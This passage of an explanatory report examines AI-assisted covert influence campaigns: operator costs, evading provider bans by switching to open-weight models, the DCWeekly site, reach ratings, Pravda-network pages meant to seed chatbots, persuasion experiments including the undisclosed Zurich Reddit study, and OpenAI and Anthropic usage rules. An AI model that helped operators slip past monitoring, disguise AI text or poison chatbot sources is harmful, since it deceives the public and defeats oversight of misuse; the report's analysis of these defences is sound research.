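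Keeping the accounts running costs more than opening them. A platform may notice if 100 supposed strangers connect from the same computer, so careful operators pay for proxies or for racks of real phones. The American startup Doublespeed sells such a service. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* describes it as a way to create content in bulk and post it through thousands of accounts. Clients pay between $1,500 and $7,500 a month for access to its phones, according to Futurism's *Spam as Service*. Three months would cost $4,500 to $22,500, which is at least 13 times the $340 that the operator in the example pays for text, though Doublespeed's price also covers the content.

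Platforms also remove accounts. The Chinese operators who attacked the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi in October 2025 reported losing almost 200 in the first few days. Verifying replacements for all of them would cost about $20 at the average price on X. But a replacement starts with no followers or history. Rebuilding those takes weeks, even with software to do the posting, and the new account may be suspended too.

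### Monitoring when open models exist

AI companies can make generated text more expensive for operators by finding and closing their accounts. Musser assumed that a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to get around each ban, at an average cost of $6.84. If every draft in the example had a one in a thousand chance of leading to a ban, the operator would face about 240 bans in 90 days and pay about $1,600 to get around them, which would be tiresome but affordable. Musser found that for an operator whose only alternative is writing by hand, the model is worth using until the chance of a ban reaches about 4 per cent per draft.

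An operator who finds the monitored model too much trouble can switch to an open-weight one, which its maker can't monitor. So however good monitoring becomes, it can't cost the operator more than switching would. If the open model performs 90 per cent as well, 67.5 per cent of its drafts will be usable instead of 75 per cent. The operator in the example would then have to review about 27,000 more drafts, which would cost $1,600.

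For a campaign of 10 million tweets, Musser put the limit at under $250,000 if the open model works 90 per cent as well, far less than the $3 million that AI saves. Later in the paper, Musser gives $740,000 for a pair of models with usable shares of 75 and 70 per cent. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which gives roughly $100,000 at average values. Still, the limit clearly falls as the open model gets closer in quality to the other model, and it is zero when they are equally good.

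In 2023, an operator who wanted a good open model might have had to adapt an existing one. Musser assumed this would cost $600 and estimated that it would pay off after about 130,000 posts, so the campaign in the example would have been large enough. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only after 410 million posts, which is why Musser doubted that even governments would do it.

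The gap between open and closed models has since narrowed. The Next Web reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash matched the best closed models on some coding tasks and trailed them on hard reasoning, but writing comments on Facebook posts doesn't require much hard reasoning. The licence allows operators to run a private copy of the model, though this takes far more than an ordinary computer. On cost alone, then, operators who leave a provider to avoid monitoring have very little reason to give up AI.

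Many operators have stayed with the AI providers anyway. Musser noted that fake accounts on Twitter had mistakenly posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, which suggests that their operators were using the most familiar tool and not reading its output. Such operators may not be comparing prices.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

All these figures are estimates of what an operator could save. The best evidence of what one operation did with AI is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site laundered invented stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying yachts, and surrounded them with ordinary news to look genuine. The researchers collected 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023.

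The operators started using AI in the middle of that period. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word from a few other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and often replaced the outlet's name with its own. From that day, its articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere. One carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers could therefore compare the site before and after that date.

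The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had slumped in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the slump as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They had no information about the site's costs, and they couldn't rule out that the operators had hired people or reorganised at the same time.

Cheaper writing can't be the whole explanation, because copying and pasting was already almost free. But the operators could only copy articles that already had the slant they wanted, and a handful of partisan sites publish only so many. With a model, they could have a neutral story, or a Russian one, rewritten in English with the right bias. Some articles accidentally included instructions to use a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government. Other leaks show that the model also scored source articles for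 importance, presumably to help the operators choose which ones to use.

The site's subjects changed as well. An automated classifier scored October's articles much higher for guns and crime than June's, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The average article also mixed more topics, with a statistical measure of topic diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. This is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range. The new sources, which included Fox News and Russian state media, are more direct evidence. Wack and colleagues say the shift may have been an unintended result of the new method.

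To find out whether quality suffered, they surveyed 880 American adults online, using ten randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. They asked readers how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Readers of articles from either period were more likely to agree with the claim than people who had not read the article. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

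This was a good result for the operators, because professional partisan writers wrote the older articles. The model, an early one by current standards, roughly matched them while the site published more than twice as much. But the survey showed people the articles and asked for their opinion immediately, whereas DCWeekly's operators had to find readers first. Most of the additional articles were probably there only to make the site look busy.

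## Whether these campaigns reach and persuade people

Reaching people and persuading them are separate problems for an operator, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. An operation may get a million views for a joke about a politician without changing any votes. It may also change one person's mind through a patient private conversation that leaves no public trace.

Evidence on reach and evidence on persuasion come from different sources. AI providers and platforms can count views and followers but can't see what readers believe. Experimenters can measure beliefs, but usually among people they recruited, as in the DCWeekly survey, rather than people who came across the material on their own.

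### Seven posts from one prompt

The reach of two influence operations is hard to compare because nearly everything about them differs. One batch of posts from the Rybar network, in the operation OpenAI calls Fish Food, comes closer to a natural experiment. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

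The same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt, so AI authorship can't explain the gap in views. OpenAI thinks the follower counts probably do, and the figures mostly fit. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. That leaves a factor of three or four for something else to explain, such as the wording or X's recommendation system.

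Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, so the operators may have given the best tweet to the biggest account. OpenAI also doesn't know how the texts got from ChatGPT to the accounts, none of which declared a link to Rybar. The view count on X only measures how many times a post appeared on a screen.

Follower counts matter less on platforms like TikTok, which shows people many videos from accounts they don't follow. Newstop Africa, the invented news brand, had a TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers and 56 videos. According to OpenAI, the most popular video got 63,300 views and the least popular got 87. However, OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the brand's YouTube videos or that the media had cited them.

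Many operations reach few people. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi uploaded the same video to one YouTube channel three times. A month after the first upload, no version had more than four views. The most popular meme OpenAI found from the campaign on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. Platforms had already removed many of the campaign's accounts, so some posts with larger audiences may have disappeared before OpenAI looked.

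### How far the operations of 2026 got

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Breakout ratings ranging from One to Five, whereas none of OpenAI's first five cases rated above Two. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese operation with one of the lowest ratings. Its users generated comments and cartoons about American trade policy. CyberScoop reports the rating for a second Chinese campaign, which opposed American data centres.

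| Category | Operation | Basis for the rating | Rated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Kenyan batches of 50 posts | One platform, no real audience found | Anthropic |
| One | Tech and Tariffs | One platform, little or no engagement with most posts | OpenAI |
| Two | Chinese campaign against data centres | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity | OpenAI |
| Two | LKM's 70 news sites | Own sites and matching X accounts | Anthropic |
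| Two | Platform aimed at Malaysia | Several platforms, no spread into real communities | Anthropic |
| Two | MEK-linked network | Own media and supporting accounts | Anthropic |
| Two | Bogus Bylines, comments | Little engagement | OpenAI |
| Three | Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | Anthropic |
| Three | Fake news in Bangladesh | Matching videos on several channels and platforms | Anthropic |
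| Three | UAE-linked campaign | Activity on several platforms | Anthropic |
| Three (top) | Fish Food | Wide spread on X and Telegram, no mainstream coverage | OpenAI |
| Four (low) | Trolling Stone | Articles on Argentine news sites | OpenAI |
| Four (low) | No Bell | Articles on African news sites | OpenAI |
| Four | Central African radio | Daily broadcasts and local news coverage | Anthropic |
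| Four | Bogus Bylines, articles | Nearly 100 articles in real outlets | OpenAI |
| Five | Dark Clark | Public response from a politician | OpenAI |

Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has placed in Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny. NPR explains that OpenAI considers Dark Clark the widest-reaching operation it has found because a politician responded in public. That politician was the Polish member of the European Parliament who reacted to news of the school event in Peru. The rating therefore depends on one chain of events, which began with an email the operators say they sent. It doesn't show how many people in Poland heard the story, or whether the politician would have viewed Ukrainians differently without it.

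The two ratings for Bogus Bylines are useful to compare because the same operators used the same AI models to write for two kinds of outlet. Their comments drew little response, but Antoniuk reports that one of the publications that ran their articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. Many of those followers will never have seen the articles, though.

OpenAI sees the same advantage for real media over fake accounts across the 30 covert operations it has exposed. The advantage is probably real, but the rating scale exaggerates it by putting an article on a small news site in Category Four however few people read it, while a tweet with 150,000 views stays in Category Three unless the media pick it up. A proper comparison would require readership figures from the news sites.

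Anthropic's use of the middle categories is also not fully consistent. It placed the UAE-linked campaign in Category Three because the campaign ran on several platforms, but it placed the Malaysian one, which also ran on several platforms, in Category Two. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three despite finding no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos. The difference between Two and Three may therefore depend on who did the rating, though the difference between One and Four is still meaningful.

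### Radio stations and state newsrooms

In Anthropic's cases, the operations that reached the most real people worked through broadcasters that already had audiences.

A Russian-speaking Claude user ran a daily content operation through Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group created the station in 2017 and paid for it. The user chose the subjects and talking points, which mostly favoured the Central African government and Wagner and attacked France and the opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts, and the user told it to avoid formatting habits that would make the text look AI-generated. To listeners, the broadcasts sounded like the work of Central African journalists.

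The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by trading places on SputnikPro, a training programme for foreign journalists that belongs to the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya, for airtime. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the content.

Claude also did some of the station's personnel work. The user had it write job descriptions and a three-strikes dismissal procedure, score employees' articles, and recommend whom to keep. When Claude pointed out that the scoring rewarded political loyalty, the user gave the criteria more neutral names and continued. The personnel work may have mattered more than the scripts, since a station that dismisses disloyal staff needs less supervision.

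Anthropic put the operation in Category Four, which usually describes material that starts on social media and spreads to the press, but gave no audience figure. Here the material started on a radio station that Wagner had founded for the purpose nine years earlier, so the operation's reach was real but did not come from AI.

The same is true of four Claude accounts whose users supplied content to Russian state media. One user was the former Sputnik Moldova editor, who also spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American service and for a Telegram channel that posed as independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude for news tickers, screen captions and voiceover scripts, drawing on Russian newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence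 service.

Anthropic could match only some of Claude's output to what the outlets published, and it can't tell what share of their work involved Claude. The matches ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast. Anthropic did not give these cases a Breakout rating. Sandu's party won the election, but the result doesn't show whether the invented claims cost it votes.

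Much of this activity was barely covert. RT's viewers can see that they are watching RT, and only the AI model's help with writing the captions is hidden. An outlet that openly belongs to a state can buy transmitters, hire presenters and keep its name for years, which a fake account can rarely do. The operators with the largest audiences in Anthropic's cases were therefore often the least covert.

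### Pages written for chatbots

Some propaganda may not need human readers. A Russian-aligned group of websites called the Pravda network republishes material from state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, estimated that the network published more than three million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and attract few visitors. The organisation suggested that they might be meant for the software that collects text for AI models, and called the technique "LLM grooming".

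The articles could affect a chatbot if a developer includes them in a model's training data, or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web to answer a question. The second is easier to test because the answer often includes a link.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published the most alarming test in March 2025. Its staff took 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each one in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their 450 answers and debunked them in nearly half.

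Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. About 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the Pravda network, often to say that it was unreliable. Most of the references came in answers about claims that few other sites had covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and they found little sign of successful manipulation.

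NewsGuard's choice of prompts helps reconcile the two results. It chose claims that the network was already promoting, and two-thirds of its prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked for help with it. Its test shows how chatbots can fail, while the other test is somewhat closer to what an ordinary user would see. The think tank ISD found a similar pattern later in 2025, when it asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. About 18 per cent of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, and the share was higher for loaded questions than for neutral ones.

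Operators can still exploit gaps in coverage. An operator who invents a claim is, for a while, the only source on it, so a chatbot that searches for the claim will find the operator's pages first. These tests are also more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models. None of the tests measured whether readers believed the chatbots' answers.

### Persuasion under test conditions

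*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports the standard early experiment on AI-written propaganda. The researchers took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, now a very old model, write new ones making the same points. One article argued that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. The researchers then surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021.

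Of people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the prompt or discarded articles that did not make the claim, the AI versions could be as persuasive as the originals. The effects are large partly because many people have no settled opinion about such subjects and will agree with the only article they have seen.

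In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about political issues, 707 in all. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Further training for persuasiveness raised the effect by up to 51 per cent and could make a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Changing the prompt raised the effect by up to 27 per cent, and telling the model to pack in facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added less than one point on average. The most heavily optimised model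 moved people by about 16 points. When researchers tested some of the conversations again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which would do little to deter a covert operator. A model told to make as many factual claims as possible seems to run out of true ones and start making false ones.

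Opinions about candidates were harder to move. About two months before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had measured for campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points, perhaps because those voters had heard less about the candidates than Americans had about Trump.

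### The Reddit experiment

Participants in those two studies knew they were talking to an AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a test on people who didn't know, without asking for their consent.

Between November 2024 and March 2025 the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with several million members. Users state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Some comments were generic. For others, a second model guessed the original poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the AI could tailor its arguments to them. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

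In a draft paper, the researchers reported that users awarded deltas to 17 or 18 per cent of the generic and personalised comments, and to 9 per cent of a third type, which imitated the forum's usual style. The rate for human commenters was about 3 per cent. Personalisation made almost no difference, which agrees with the *Science* study.

The figures show that covert AI comments can persuade people, but r/changemyview is about the most favourable place for them. Its users ask for counterarguments, read them carefully and get social credit for admitting they were wrong. A delta is also a polite public gesture. It doesn't show that the user still held the new view a week later, and the draft has no follow-up survey. The draft was never formally published, so outsiders have had little chance to check its comparison with human commenters.

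The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 after the researchers told them about it. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had changed their design after the university's ethics committee reviewed it. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts.

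The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it and that asking for consent would have ruined the test. They also argued that the public needed to know about a technique that hostile operators could already use. The last point has some force, since disclosed experiments can't answer the researchers' question. But the experiment also did harm, because people had discussed sexual violence with an invented person who claimed to have experienced it. The researchers had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on archived posts from the same forum without deceiving anyone. However, that method relies on evaluators to judge the arguments and doesn't record whether the original poster changed their mind.

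The university formally warned the lead researcher and said its ethics committee would be stricter in future. The researchers decided not to publish.

### From experiments to covert posts

Experiments differ from campaigns most obviously in how much attention people give the messages. Participants in the *Science* study were paid and typically spent about nine minutes on a conversation, while someone scrolling through X may give a post a second or two. If one viewer in a hundred read a post attentively, and one in a hundred of those readers changed their mind, the most popular Fish Food tweet would have persuaded about 15 people and the least popular nobody.

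The content also differs. Models in the experiments were most persuasive with long answers full of factual claims. Covert operators often ask for short, colloquial comments, as the Tech and Tariffs users did, which leave little room for evidence.

Participants knew they were talking to a machine, and it is less clear how much that matters. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy messages with different labels. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. If that holds more widely, a covert operator gains little by hiding its use of AI.

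Hiding the use of AI could even make a campaign less persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 without telling them which. People who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more. They may find it easier to concede to a machine, or being persuaded so politely may have led them to think their opponent was one. But a persona can claim experience that a chatbot can't, such as service in a war.

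Covert operations usually hide their sponsor, and these studies didn't test the effect of revealing it. A reader who learns that Russia paid for an article may discount it heavily, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The best evidence on covert posts in real feeds predates language models. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans during the 2016 election campaign and checked which of the agency's posts had appeared in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and those who saw the most were mainly strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in people's attitudes or votes. They studied only Twitter and could have missed a small effect, but the result fits what the experiments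 suggest about attention. Another obstacle is that covert posts may mostly reach people who already agree with them.

The laboratory results seem most likely to apply to private conversations. The MEK-linked operation that impersonated an activist wrote to contacts who already trusted him. It also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic placed this network in Category Two, which is fair judging by its public spread. Nobody knows what the conversations achieved, because only the contacts could say whether the messages changed their minds.

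### How far "little effect so far" holds

Anthropic found that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, and OpenAI has said much the same about many of its cases. Outside the AI companies, Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* also describes AI-enabled operations that mass-produce poor content and get minimal engagement by publicly visible measures.

The providers are still judging the misuse of their own products. A low rating suggests that the product did little damage, while a high one can make the company's investigators look effective. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI is not neutral in the data-centre case, since it has been raising money to build data centres in the United States. OpenAI described the campaign as an attempt to exploit a genuine American debate, and didn't use the case to dismiss the opposition as foreign. But the public has to take the rating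 largely on trust, because OpenAI holds the prompts that connect the posts to the operators.

A bigger problem is that the providers' reports cover only operations they caught among their own users. Providers often catch these before the campaign has an audience, as Anthropic says it did with several, so a low rating may show that the ban came early. The reports also miss operators who run open-weight models and those who avoid detection, and operators careful enough to avoid detection may also be better at persuasion. Most of the operations that providers caught reached few people, but we can't conclude from their reports that the same is true of covert influence in general.

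Some campaigns don't need a large audience. The UAE-linked operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver to diplomats at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. Anthropic couldn't confirm whether the testimony had reached the diplomats, and kept the operation in Category Three because a higher rating would have required evidence of public attention or an effect on policy.

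Harassment needs to reach only its target. In the reports on "cyber special operations" that OpenAI examined, the Chinese user described spreading a false claim that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an invented obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America reported in 2023 that such material was circulating. The user also described provoking another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies, and claimed that X had restricted Hui Bo's account as a result. OpenAI couldn't verify everything in these reports. If they are accurate, the operation silenced a critic without persuading anyone.

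False consensus is harder to measure, but one experiment suggests that a single fake vote can start it. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied more than 100,000 comments on a news-sharing site and secretly added one positive or negative vote to some of them at random. A fake positive vote raised a comment's final rating by 25 per cent on average because later users followed it, but users tended to correct fake negative votes. The experiment measured ratings of comments, not changes in political opinion, and it doesn't show that a thousand fake accounts would have a thousand times the effect. It does show that people respond to apparent approval without noticing where it came from, an effect that a survey about one persuasive article would miss.

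Covert campaigns can also make people doubt what is real, and efforts to expose them may add to that doubt. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants became less likely to believe both false and true claims. A company runs some of the same risk when it publicises a campaign that few people saw, such as one whose videos had four views.

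## What AI providers' usage rules forbid

An AI provider sets out what people may do with its models in a usage policy, which users must accept to get access. It can't stop an editor from running a false story or a platform from recommending a fake account's post. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose investigators have exposed dozens of covert operations between them, both brought new policies into force in November 2026. Both companies forbid covert influence operations. Anthropic otherwise lets people campaign with its models, while OpenAI also bans large-scale campaigning, even when it is honest.

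### The texts in force

Under the heading "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans fake personas, accounts, media outlets and organisations that mislead people about who is speaking, how widely a view is held, or whether they are talking to a human. Its examples include sockpuppets, astroturfing and fake reviews. Users also may not hide who sponsored a message meant to influence the public or officials.

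Much of the section seems to describe Anthropic's own cases. LKM's seventy newsrooms would break a clause against spreading content through outlets that only look independent. The Turkish company behind the platform aimed at Malaysia would break two more, against building tools for deceptive campaigns and against selling them. Another clause forbids filling the sources that search engines and AI systems use with pages that misrepresent their origin. Researchers suspect the Pravda network of doing something similar. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company already prohibited fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but under separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's separate guidance on agents forbids artificial likes and comments, and also reporting people in bulk, which one Chinese operator claimed to have done to a dissident.

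OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) covers the same subjects in far fewer words. Users may not "manipulate or deceive people", and the examples include deceit, spam and impersonation. A separate item bans "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", where demobilization means discouraging people from voting. An invented persona, such as a nurse from Ohio, doesn't impersonate a real person, so OpenAI would have to treat it as deceit. The policy doesn't mention astroturfing, but a help article, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, uses the word and prohibits fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters and comments.

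| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake personas | General bans on deceit and impersonation | Explicit ban |
| Astroturfing | Explicit ban in the help article on campaigning | Explicit ban |
| Hidden sponsorship | No specific rule; would have to count as deceit | Explicit ban if the message is meant to influence opinion or decisions |
| State-run influence | Ban on foreign and domestic election interference | No separate rule; the ban on deceptive campaigns applies to every user |
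| Political campaigning | Ban on campaign messages at scale | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive |
| Fake reviews | No specific rule; would have to count as deceit or spam | Explicit ban |
| Barred countries | No list in the usage policy | Separate policy on supported regions |

Both companies can make exceptions for governments. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI can approve national security and intelligence uses case by case. It sets some limits on these, including on mass domestic surveillance, but neither company's usage policy lists covert persuasion among the uses an exception can't cover. This omission isn't evidence that either company has ever allowed covert persuasion, but it matters because democracies also run covert campaigns, as the French network in Africa showed.

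Country rules exclude people regardless of what they intend to do. According to Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that it can exclude a company because of where it is based or who owns it, which affects subsidiaries of parent companies in unsupported regions. Under such a rule, the provider doesn't have to prove that an operator was deceiving anyone. But it does have to work out where the operator is or who owns the business, and people who run fake accounts are used to hiding both.

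### From banning campaigns to banning deception

OpenAI's early rules focused on the products developers built. According to the policy's change log, the company clarified in February 2021 that developers could not build tweet or Instagram generators. Developers also had to register their applications until November 2022, when OpenAI replaced registration with monitoring.

In March 2023 OpenAI banned products for political campaigning or lobbying. The ban covered campaign chatbots, large volumes of campaign material and messages aimed at particular demographic groups. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reported that the ban made an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". OpenAI soon used the rule against FiscalNote, a Washington company, over how it advertised the technology. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply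 ChatGPT to politics* described this as the first known case of its kind.

Users found it hard to tell how far the ban went. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, as telling The New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow". The poster thought this contradicted another OpenAI policy. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, that it was being cautious because it was still finding out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion.

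OpenAI has kept the ban but now defines it more precisely. The help article defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech, analyse polls or plan an event, but not to produce emails, posts or advertisements for segments of the electorate, even if a person checks each one, or to decide which voter should get which message. OpenAI says these limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The company repeated the ban ahead of the US midterm elections in an October 2026 addition to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), and said it would continue to refuse political advertisements.

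Anthropic started with a broader ban and has since dropped most of it. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position", as well as lobbying officials about laws or regulations. Read literally, the policy would have stopped a parents' group from using Claude to write a leaflet asking for a pedestrian crossing.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the company had considered a blanket ban appropriate while the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown, but that users complained it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore narrowed the ban to political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) treated creating campaign content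 as a legitimate request that Claude should fulfil.

The November 2026 version also dropped the rule on targeting. The deleted clause, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The persuasion experiments partly support this change, since tailoring made little difference. They more strongly support OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots, since conversations were more persuasive than written messages. But there are reasons besides persuasion to restrict targeting. Voters may not want a campaign to build a profile of them, and a party that addresses each voter separately can make contradictory promises.

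Anthropic also relaxed its rules on publishing. Its earlier policies treated automatically generated and published news and other media content as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure that AI was used. Rijo reports that this category is no longer on the high-risk list. A site like LKM's would still break the rules because it hides its common origin, but an openly owned site no longer breaks them just by automatically publishing unreviewed AI articles.

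### One request, four users

Some usage rules forbid certain kinds of content. Anthropic, for example, doesn't allow sexually explicit content, and it can check whether a user has broken that rule by reading what Claude wrote. The rules on covert influence are different because they forbid certain uses of content. The same paragraph can be acceptable when one person posts it and deceptive when another does, and the model has access only to the paragraph and the conversation around it.

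Suppose a town council has provisionally approved a warehouse and is inviting comments before its final decision. A user asks for 200 differently worded comments against the approval. Exactly the same request could come from a residents' group whose members will each sign one comment, an agency that will post them under invented names, a researcher building a test set, or a company that is hiding its interest in the outcome.

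| User | Anthropic | OpenAI | What the provider could know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents' group | Probably allowed | Not campaigning as OpenAI defines it, but possibly lobbying | What the user says about the group, but not whether 200 people will sign |
| Agency | Forbidden | Forbidden as deceit | The invented names, if the agency asks the model for them |
| Researcher | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | The stated purpose, and perhaps a university account |
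| Company | Forbidden as hidden sponsorship | Probably forbidden as deceit or lobbying | The company's name, if it uses its own account |

The residents have the best case, but it is still open to some doubt. The council could see that somebody had organised 200 identical form letters, whereas 200 differently worded comments each look as if the signatory wrote them alone. Anthropic forbids using networks of "ostensibly independent" accounts to hide a common source, and a strict reader might apply that rule here. The better reading is that it doesn't apply, because 200 real people do oppose the warehouse and the residents aren't exaggerating their support. They could remove the doubt by telling the council that the group had helped draft the comments.

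OpenAI's rules could well forbid the residents' request that the council change its mind, because they ban lobbying and neither the policy nor the help article defines the term. The request isn't campaigning, which OpenAI bans separately, because an argument about a warehouse involves no candidate, party or ballot measure. If the town put the warehouse to a referendum, the request would become campaigning and OpenAI would clearly forbid it, even if the signatures were genuine. Anthropic's 2024 policy would have forbidden it even without a referendum, as advocacy for a position.

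Whether the researcher's request is allowed depends on what happens to the comments. Anthropic prohibits fake personas created "in order to mislead people", and comments that stay on a researcher's computer don't mislead anyone. However, Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns has no explicit exemption for research, unlike its section on computer security. If the researcher then used the comments to train software that detects astroturfing, they would need Anthropic's permission under a separate rule against using Claude's output to train an AI model. OpenAI's training rule covers only models meant to compete with its own, so a detector would probably be fine. But OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", which might apply if the researcher's real aim was to find out whether ChatGPT would refuse.

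Anthropic and OpenAI would both object to the agency inventing commenters. If the company paid real residents to sign instead, Anthropic's sponsorship clause would still apply, because the council wouldn't know who was behind the comments. OpenAI would have to argue that the hidden payment was deceit, or that the whole exercise was lobbying.

A provider can look beyond the wording of one request to the user's earlier conversations, uploaded files and account details. It can't see the council's inbox, and an agency that has read the rules will claim to be a residents' group. But many operators don't try to disguise their purpose, and the Trolling Stone users even pasted in their working instructions. A series of requests can also reveal a purpose that a single request leaves unclear. The Kenyan operator's batches of posts looked more innocent by themselves, but the operator also requested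 advertisements for retail brands, which a residents' group wouldn't need.

Anthropic has also lowered its standard of proof. Its previous policy allowed it to act when it learned of a violation. Rijo points out that it may now act when it suspects one, though it has added a warning to the possible penalties. The lower standard suits rules about how text is used, because a provider will rarely know for certain what happened to a text after it left the chat window. But it also means that honest residents could lose their accounts over a request that only looks suspicious.

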